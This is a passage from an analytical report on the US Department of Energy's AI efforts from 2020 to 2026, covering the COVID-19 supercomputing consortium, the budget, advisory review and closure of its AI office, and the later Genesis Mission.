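The best-known result came from work done before the consortium formed. Early in 2020, researchers at Oak Ridge used Summit to look for existing compounds that might stick to the spike protein the virus uses to enter human cells. They first simulated how the protein's atoms move, because its shape keeps changing. They then used docking software to test each compound in many positions against those shapes and score the fit. This narrowed more than 8,000 compounds to 77. The work was ordinary simulation, based on the physics of how molecules attract and repel each other.

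A good score means only that a compound might bind. Jeremy Smith of the University of Tennessee, one of the scientists behind the screen, continued the search with consortium time on Summit and Google's cloud, and laboratory tests followed. By 2022 this work had found several new inhibitors of viral proteins and three already approved drugs that made live virus less infectious. Brase and colleagues report that two of the three were in clinical trials. That is real progress from a list of 8,000, but hydroxychloroquine also worked against the virus in a dish and then failed in patients. David Turek of IBM made a similar point about cancer to Behr (2020), in *Inside DOE’s battle against the coronavirus*, saying that oncologists can cure any cancer in the lab but run into trouble outside it.

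Daniel Faissol's team at Lawrence Livermore relied on machine learning to design antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to block a virus. An antibody is a chain of amino acids, and each position can hold any of 20 kinds. Varying just 31 positions gives 20^31, or about 2 × 10^40, possible designs, too many for any computer to simulate. So the team used a machine-learning program to pick promising changes, and simulations to estimate how tightly each new design would bind to the spike. In the spring of 2020 the team chose about 20 designs to make and test. This project also began before the consortium. Its best result came in 2024, when the team reported in *Nature* that it had redesigned an existing antibody that the Omicron variant could evade, and restored its potency in laboratory tests.

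Jennifer Diaz of Mount Sinai in New York used Summit to look for pairs of drugs that work better together than alone. Her team predicted the effects from data on how drugs change the activity of genes. It made 35 billion predictions and narrowed them to about ten pairs, which were still in laboratory testing when Brase and colleagues wrote.

One useful but discouraging finding came from Mahmoud Moradi of the University of Arkansas, who had consortium time to simulate the spike in motion. He told Behr in May 2020 that he had become "very skeptical" of the picture of the protein that drug designers were using, and he doubted that anyone would have a really effective drug against the spike within a few months. That November, US regulators authorized the first antibody against it, Eli Lilly's bamlanivimab, which its developers had found in the blood of a recovered patient.

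Brouillette's claim that AI was "absolutely key" is therefore only partly right. AI was key to the antibody designs, and Berkeley's COVIDScholar used language processing to search tens of thousands of new papers for connections. But the fast early screen for drug compounds, which best fits his description of a head start, relied on conventional simulation.

The laboratories also did a lot of COVID-19 work that had little to do with AI. They used their X-ray and neutron sources to work out the structures of the virus's proteins, which the simulations needed as a starting point. Fifteen laboratories worked together on shortages of masks, ventilators and test supplies, and planned to 3D-print prototypes and give manufacturers the molds. Pfizer used Argonne's X-ray source while developing its antiviral Paxlovid, so that source may have been the department's clearest contribution to a COVID-19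 treatment.

### What the consortium achieved

The consortium received its first proposal on 24 March, and the first project started on 26 March. A normal competition for time on a large DOE machine takes months.

The scientific output is harder to judge. By the end of 2021 the projects had produced more than 70 papers, datasets and other products, well under one per project. One project, at Michigan State University, had ten accepted papers, so dozens of others presumably had nothing to list yet. No drug found by the consortium's projects appears to have been approved as a treatment for COVID-19. Brase and colleagues, who were assessing their own work, call the direct effect on the pandemic "mixed".

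The consortium's projects closest to patients did worst, partly because medical teams had little experience with supercomputers and partly because patient data were hard to get. The organizers wished they had involved the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention early on. Because there were no contracts to protect trade secrets, the consortium supported only work that scientists could publish. This suited universities but excluded much of drug companies' work.

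The consortium's computers also came too late to shape the first vaccines. Moderna gave its vaccine to a first volunteer on 16 March 2020, the day IBM and its partners settled on their plan for the consortium. The computers could still help researchers explain the virus or track its mutations.

Without a comparison, it is impossible to say how much the consortium added. Oak Ridge and Livermore had started without it, and NSF had offered time on its own machines on 5 March, so some of the 114 projects would surely have gone ahead anyway, perhaps a few weeks later. The reviewers turned down or left unsupported nearly half of the 200-odd proposals. Tracking those that narrowly missed would have given a rough idea of how much the free computing time helped, but nobody seems to have done so.

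The consortium stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022. Its organizers wanted a permanent successor, the National Strategic Computing Reserve, which was still a proposal at that point. The Trump White House had suggested it in December 2020, and the Biden White House had outlined it in October 2021. The model was the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise the military their planes in an emergency. Computer owners would sign agreements in advance, covering payment and trade secrets, and would rehearse for emergencies.

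## How the AI office worked and what became of it, 2020–2026

The AI office started with nine borrowed employees. For fiscal 2020 it had $2.5 million from the department's general administration account, enough for seven full-time posts. On 10 February 2020, six days after Cheryl Ingstad became director, the Trump administration asked Congress to give the office its own account for fiscal 2021, with $4.9 million and 12 posts.

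### A large job for a small staff

The U.S. Department of Energy's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Request* (2020) made the office responsible for "coordinating and overseeing" all the department's AI work. Ingstad's staff would write DOE's AI strategy, look for gaps in its research, find partners in industry and abroad, and help with recruitment. OMB, the White House budget office, also expected the AI office to provide "Department-wide guidance and oversight".

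Twelve people could write a strategy for a department with 17 laboratories, but they would find it much harder to oversee the work. The whole funding request was for salaries, travel, contractors and other running costs, so the office would have no research money to award, and a laboratory that ignored it would lose very little. Ingstad's staff seem to have known this. The last item in their six-point plan was to "secure authorities, direction and resources".

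The office's ambitions grew anyway. In early 2020 it shared Brouillette's aim of a world-leading enterprise. By 19 January 2021, Trump's last full day in office, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* web page said that DOE should become the government's "lead agency in the civilian use" of AI. The page also listed First Five, a consortium the office had announced in August 2020 to develop AI tools for first responders.

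### How many AI projects did DOE have?

The office's most useful product was probably the AI Exchange, a database of DOE's AI projects with a contact for each. Researchers could use it to find out whether anyone else in the department had worked on a similar problem. Margaret Lentz, who built it with two other DOE employees, won a government award for the work.

In March 2020 the database held "over 300" projects, although Brouillette had counted more than 600 two months earlier. He probably included more of the laboratories' work. His figure covered both DOE and its laboratories, whereas the office's first request for information had left the laboratories out, according to material it gave the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board. Neither Brouillette nor the office explained the difference. Even 600 may have been too low, since Berkeley alone had more than one hundred projects.

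The total also depended on what counted as AI. NNSA's answers to the request included software that distinguishes earthquakes from underground explosions, a good use of machine learning, and a plan to fetch drums of radioactive material with an automated forklift, using "mature commercially available technologies".

According to the answers that the office compiled, most of the projects applied existing AI methods to problems that suited them, and DOE was not developing new methods on the scale it could. It had not yet invested deeply in several subjects that the office considered critical, including biased data, privacy and deliberate attacks on AI systems.

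### Where the AI money went

Brouillette requested more than $250 million for AI in fiscal 2021. Less than 2 percent of that was for the AI office, and $125 million was for the Office of Science.

| | Fiscal 2020 | Requested for 2021 | Congress's decision for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI office | $2.5 million | $4.9 million | No separate account |
| AI research in the Office of Science | $71 million | $125 million | At least $100 million |
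| Office of Science, total | $7.00 billion | $5.84 billion | $7.03 billion |

The budget that proposed $54 million more for AI research would also have cut the Office of Science as a whole by almost 17 percent, or about $1.2 billion. The cut would have hurt AI research too, because much of DOE's advantage in AI lay in data from its scientific instruments. Brouillette's advisers made this point in March 2020, citing Argonne's X-ray source and Oak Ridge's neutron source. The budget would have cut the program that runs both by 13 percent and reduced spending on their upgrades (Peterson 2020, *FY21 Budget Request*).

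Peterson expected Congress to reject the cuts, as it had in earlier years, and it did. The U.S. Congress' *Division D Energy and Water Statement FY21* directed the Office of Science to spend "not less than" $100 million on AI and to focus on speeding up discovery at its large facilities. Peterson's *Final FY21 Appropriations* (2021) puts the previous year's figure at $71 million. The new amount was still far below the $300 million for DOE that the National Security Commission on AI, which Perry had addressed in November 2019, recommended in March 2020.

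*Energy and Water Development* (Holt and Clark, 2021) reports that Congress refused the AI office its own account. Any money for 2021 presumably came from the general administration budget again, so the office had to compete with the department's other overheads.

### The advisers' review

The working group that studied AI at Perry's request had ten outside members besides its leaders, Samantha Ravich and Thomas Rosenbaum. Three came from Johns Hopkins University. The others included Jason Matheny, who directed a Georgetown University center on technology and security, and Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories who later ran NNSA. The group interviewed DOE's leaders and visited four of the department's 17 laboratories. It presented preliminary findings on 12 March 2020 and dated its final report 10 August.

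Its members praised the laboratories' research but found three problems with how DOE managed it:

- DOE had no system for sharing data, models and lessons between projects, so every AI project had "to start anew". Scientists told the group that they had to become AI experts just to do their own research.
- Projects neglected the security of AI systems and their data.
- People who wanted to specialize in AI had no clear career path at DOE, which made them hard to recruit and keep.

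Although it comes from only four laboratories, the evidence for the first problem is good because the scientists described it themselves and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The claim about security has weaker support. In March the group wrote that security "appears to be only a secondary or tangential concern" in AI projects. By August it warned that the neglect "threatens our entire national security apparatus", but it did not describe any breach at DOE. Its main new evidence was an audit that found the Pentagon protected AI data poorly. The audit gave DOE a fair reason to check its own systems but did not prove they were unsafe.

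Ravich and Rosenbaum's group wanted DOE to create a "DOE-wide AI Capability." In the March version of the plan, a central facility would have a branch office in every laboratory. The center would have computing power, software, AI specialists and a shared store of data, organized for use in AI and sorted by sensitivity. A chemist, for example, could get help from the local branch instead of learning machine learning from scratch. American companies could pay to use the facility.

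By August the group had dropped most of the detail about buildings and computers. It kept the data store and the AI specialists, and added that the new body must cover the weapons laboratories as well as the scientific ones. It also wanted firm rules on which data to collect and keep, so that the choice would not be left to individual researchers. The group called for long-term funding and said that resources were the "litmus test" of any such effort, but it never estimated its proposal's cost.

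The final report reflected poorly on Perry's AI office, which was then eleven months old. It said DOE still lacked an AI strategy "embedded in an institutional home able to operationalize the strategy", and it did not mention the office in its findings or recommendations.

### Ingstad's reply

Ingstad had answered the preliminary findings on 10 April. She agreed with many of them, including the need to share data, but she objected to the proposed center on three grounds.

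She objected that centralizing AI specialists would make them lose touch with the people who understood the power grid, a reactor or a weapons program. Specialists do need that contact, since a model trained on sensor data is of little use to someone who does not know what the sensors measure. But the group had already proposed a branch in every laboratory, and Ingstad supported this "hub and spoke" arrangement, so the two sides were closer than her letter suggests.

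She also thought the group's slogan, "AI for Science and Science of AI", was too narrow and suggested "AI for DOE". She was right on this point, because Perry had asked the advisers to consider the department's own operations as well as its research, and their final report contains little about using AI to buy equipment, issue permits or run power lines.

Ingstad's remaining objection was about authority. She wrote that the powers proposed for the new body "could be clearly defined as part of the AITO mission". In other words, DOE should give the necessary powers to the office it already had for this job. A document setting out those powers was then going through the department's approval process. She asked the advisers to address the subject in their final report, but they did not.

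Strengthening the existing office would have been simpler than creating another beside it. However, the proposed body would have needed to store data for 17 laboratories, provide computing and employ enough specialists to help scientists at all of them. An office with seven posts could not do that, even with new powers. Neither Ingstad nor the advisers said how much the work would cost or which programs should lose money to fund it.

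In March the group said that AI would eventually need "some assessment, inspection, regulation functions" and recommended that DOE start considering how to provide them. Ingstad called this "an important point", but the final list of recommendations has nothing on regulation, and the group gave no reason for the change. It had never made clear whether DOE would inspect only its own AI or other people's as well, so perhaps its members could not agree on what they meant. Nothing came of another March suggestion, that DOE begin by reviewing the ethical principles drafted for the Pentagon's AI.

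### How DOE closed the office

The office survived the change of administration in January 2021, but its aims became more modest. A later version of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* page no longer included the aim of leading the whole government in civilian AI. The 2020 budget had referred to oversight, but the staff would now "advocate for program offices" and "provide advice on trustworthy AI/ML strategies". They wrote a program plan for fiscal 2021 and 2022, with a forecast for 2023, and tried to warn colleagues about attacks designed to fool AI systems.

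In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required DOE to set up an office for critical and emerging technologies. The office opened that December, with responsibility for AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors (Taylor, 2023, *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office*). Its director, Helena Fu, also became DOE's chief AI officer. The day after the office opened, Fu told a House committee that the laboratories were using AI to improve wildfire maps and testing new AI tools for dangers.

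A DOE spokesperson then confirmed that the department had dissolved Perry's office, as FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups* reported. Most of its work went to the Office of Science and to the chief information officer, who runs the department's computer systems. The spokesperson said modern AI called for "a dedicated, cross-departmental effort". Perry had said in 2019 that he was creating almost exactly that.

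DOE does not seem to have published a formal order closing the office. A federal inventory of spending programs, OMB's *Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office Financial Assistance Program*, still describes the office's mission in the present tense and has a spending chart that runs to 2025, but an old listing is weak evidence against a direct statement from the department. Perry had created the office on his own initiative, so a later secretary probably did not need permission from Congress to close it.

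In 2025, the office's name reappeared on a U.S. Department of Energy web page, *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, which described a plan for a "Scientific Superintelligence" laboratory. The laboratory would be under Ritankar Das, an entrepreneur who had recently joined DOE as chief technology officer for AI. The team would gather data from all 17 DOE laboratories to train foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. It would also explore building a "self-driving" laboratory, in which AI chooses and runs experiments. The page listed a team of four and gave its contact as "The Office of Placeholder", at the address of the renewable energy office. This was evidently a new project using the old name, and the unfinished page is weak evidence that the laboratory was operating.

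### The Office of AI and Quantum

On 20 November 2025, DOE announced a reorganization that included an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described the new office's job as leading and coordinating the department's work on advanced supercomputers and AI. Fu's former office became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025) does not list Perry's office among either the existing or the abolished offices, which is consistent with its having closed two years earlier.

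Both offices report to Darío Gil, the under secretary for science (McKenzie, 2025, *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*). Like Dabbar in 2019, Gil has no authority over NNSA's weapons laboratories.

DOE said little at first about what the new office would do. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that it might take over some of the emerging-technology office's functions. Cho reported that some scientists worried DOE would form the new offices by carving pieces out of the Office of Science. That would be a change from 2019, when Perry's office received no research programs. It could give the AI office some power within the department and take some away from the scientists who now decide how to spend the money.

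### The Genesis Mission and the 2020 proposal

Four days after the reorganization, Trump signed the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and directed the secretary of energy to build a single secure platform for data, computers and AI models. Much of this resembles what the advisers had wanted five years earlier.

| | Advisers' proposal, 2020 | Genesis Mission order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
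| Data | One store for all the laboratories, sorted by sensitivity | Government, company and open scientific data on one platform |
| Computing | Government supercomputers and commercial cloud services | DOE supercomputers and secure cloud services |
| AI | Shared tools, and research on AI itself | Foundation models for science, and AI agents that test ideas |
| Experiments | AI connected to large instruments | Robotic laboratories that AI can direct |
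| Staff | A professional career path in AI | Fellowships, internships and apprenticeships |
| Timetable | None | A first working version within 270 days |

The resemblance does not show that anyone in 2025 was working from the 2020 report. Anybody looking at 17 laboratories with separate data and some of the world's largest computers might have proposed connecting them. Das's team had much the same plan for its own laboratory.

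Trump's order also differs from the advisers' proposal. The advisers were trying to fix a management problem, and much of their proposal is about tracking projects, labeling data and giving specialists a career path. The order starts from the discoveries that AI might make and directs DOE to choose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges. It has no close equivalent to the career path, which the advisers considered essential for keeping good people. It provides for internships but doesn't set out the jobs that would follow them.

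AI had also changed. In March 2020 the advisers dismissed much of industry's AI research as "narrow-focused," citing targeted advertising as an example. Two months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a wide range of tasks. By 2025 DOE needed the companies' help with AI at least as much as the companies needed its data, and under the order, the department had to arrange partnerships with them.

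The Genesis Mission also has much stronger backing than Perry's office had. The order makes the secretary responsible for it, the only DOE official with authority over both Gil's laboratories and NNSA's. Like Trump's 2019 order on AI, the order provided no money of its own. Gil has since told Congress that DOE has begun awarding funds for scientific AI models under the program.
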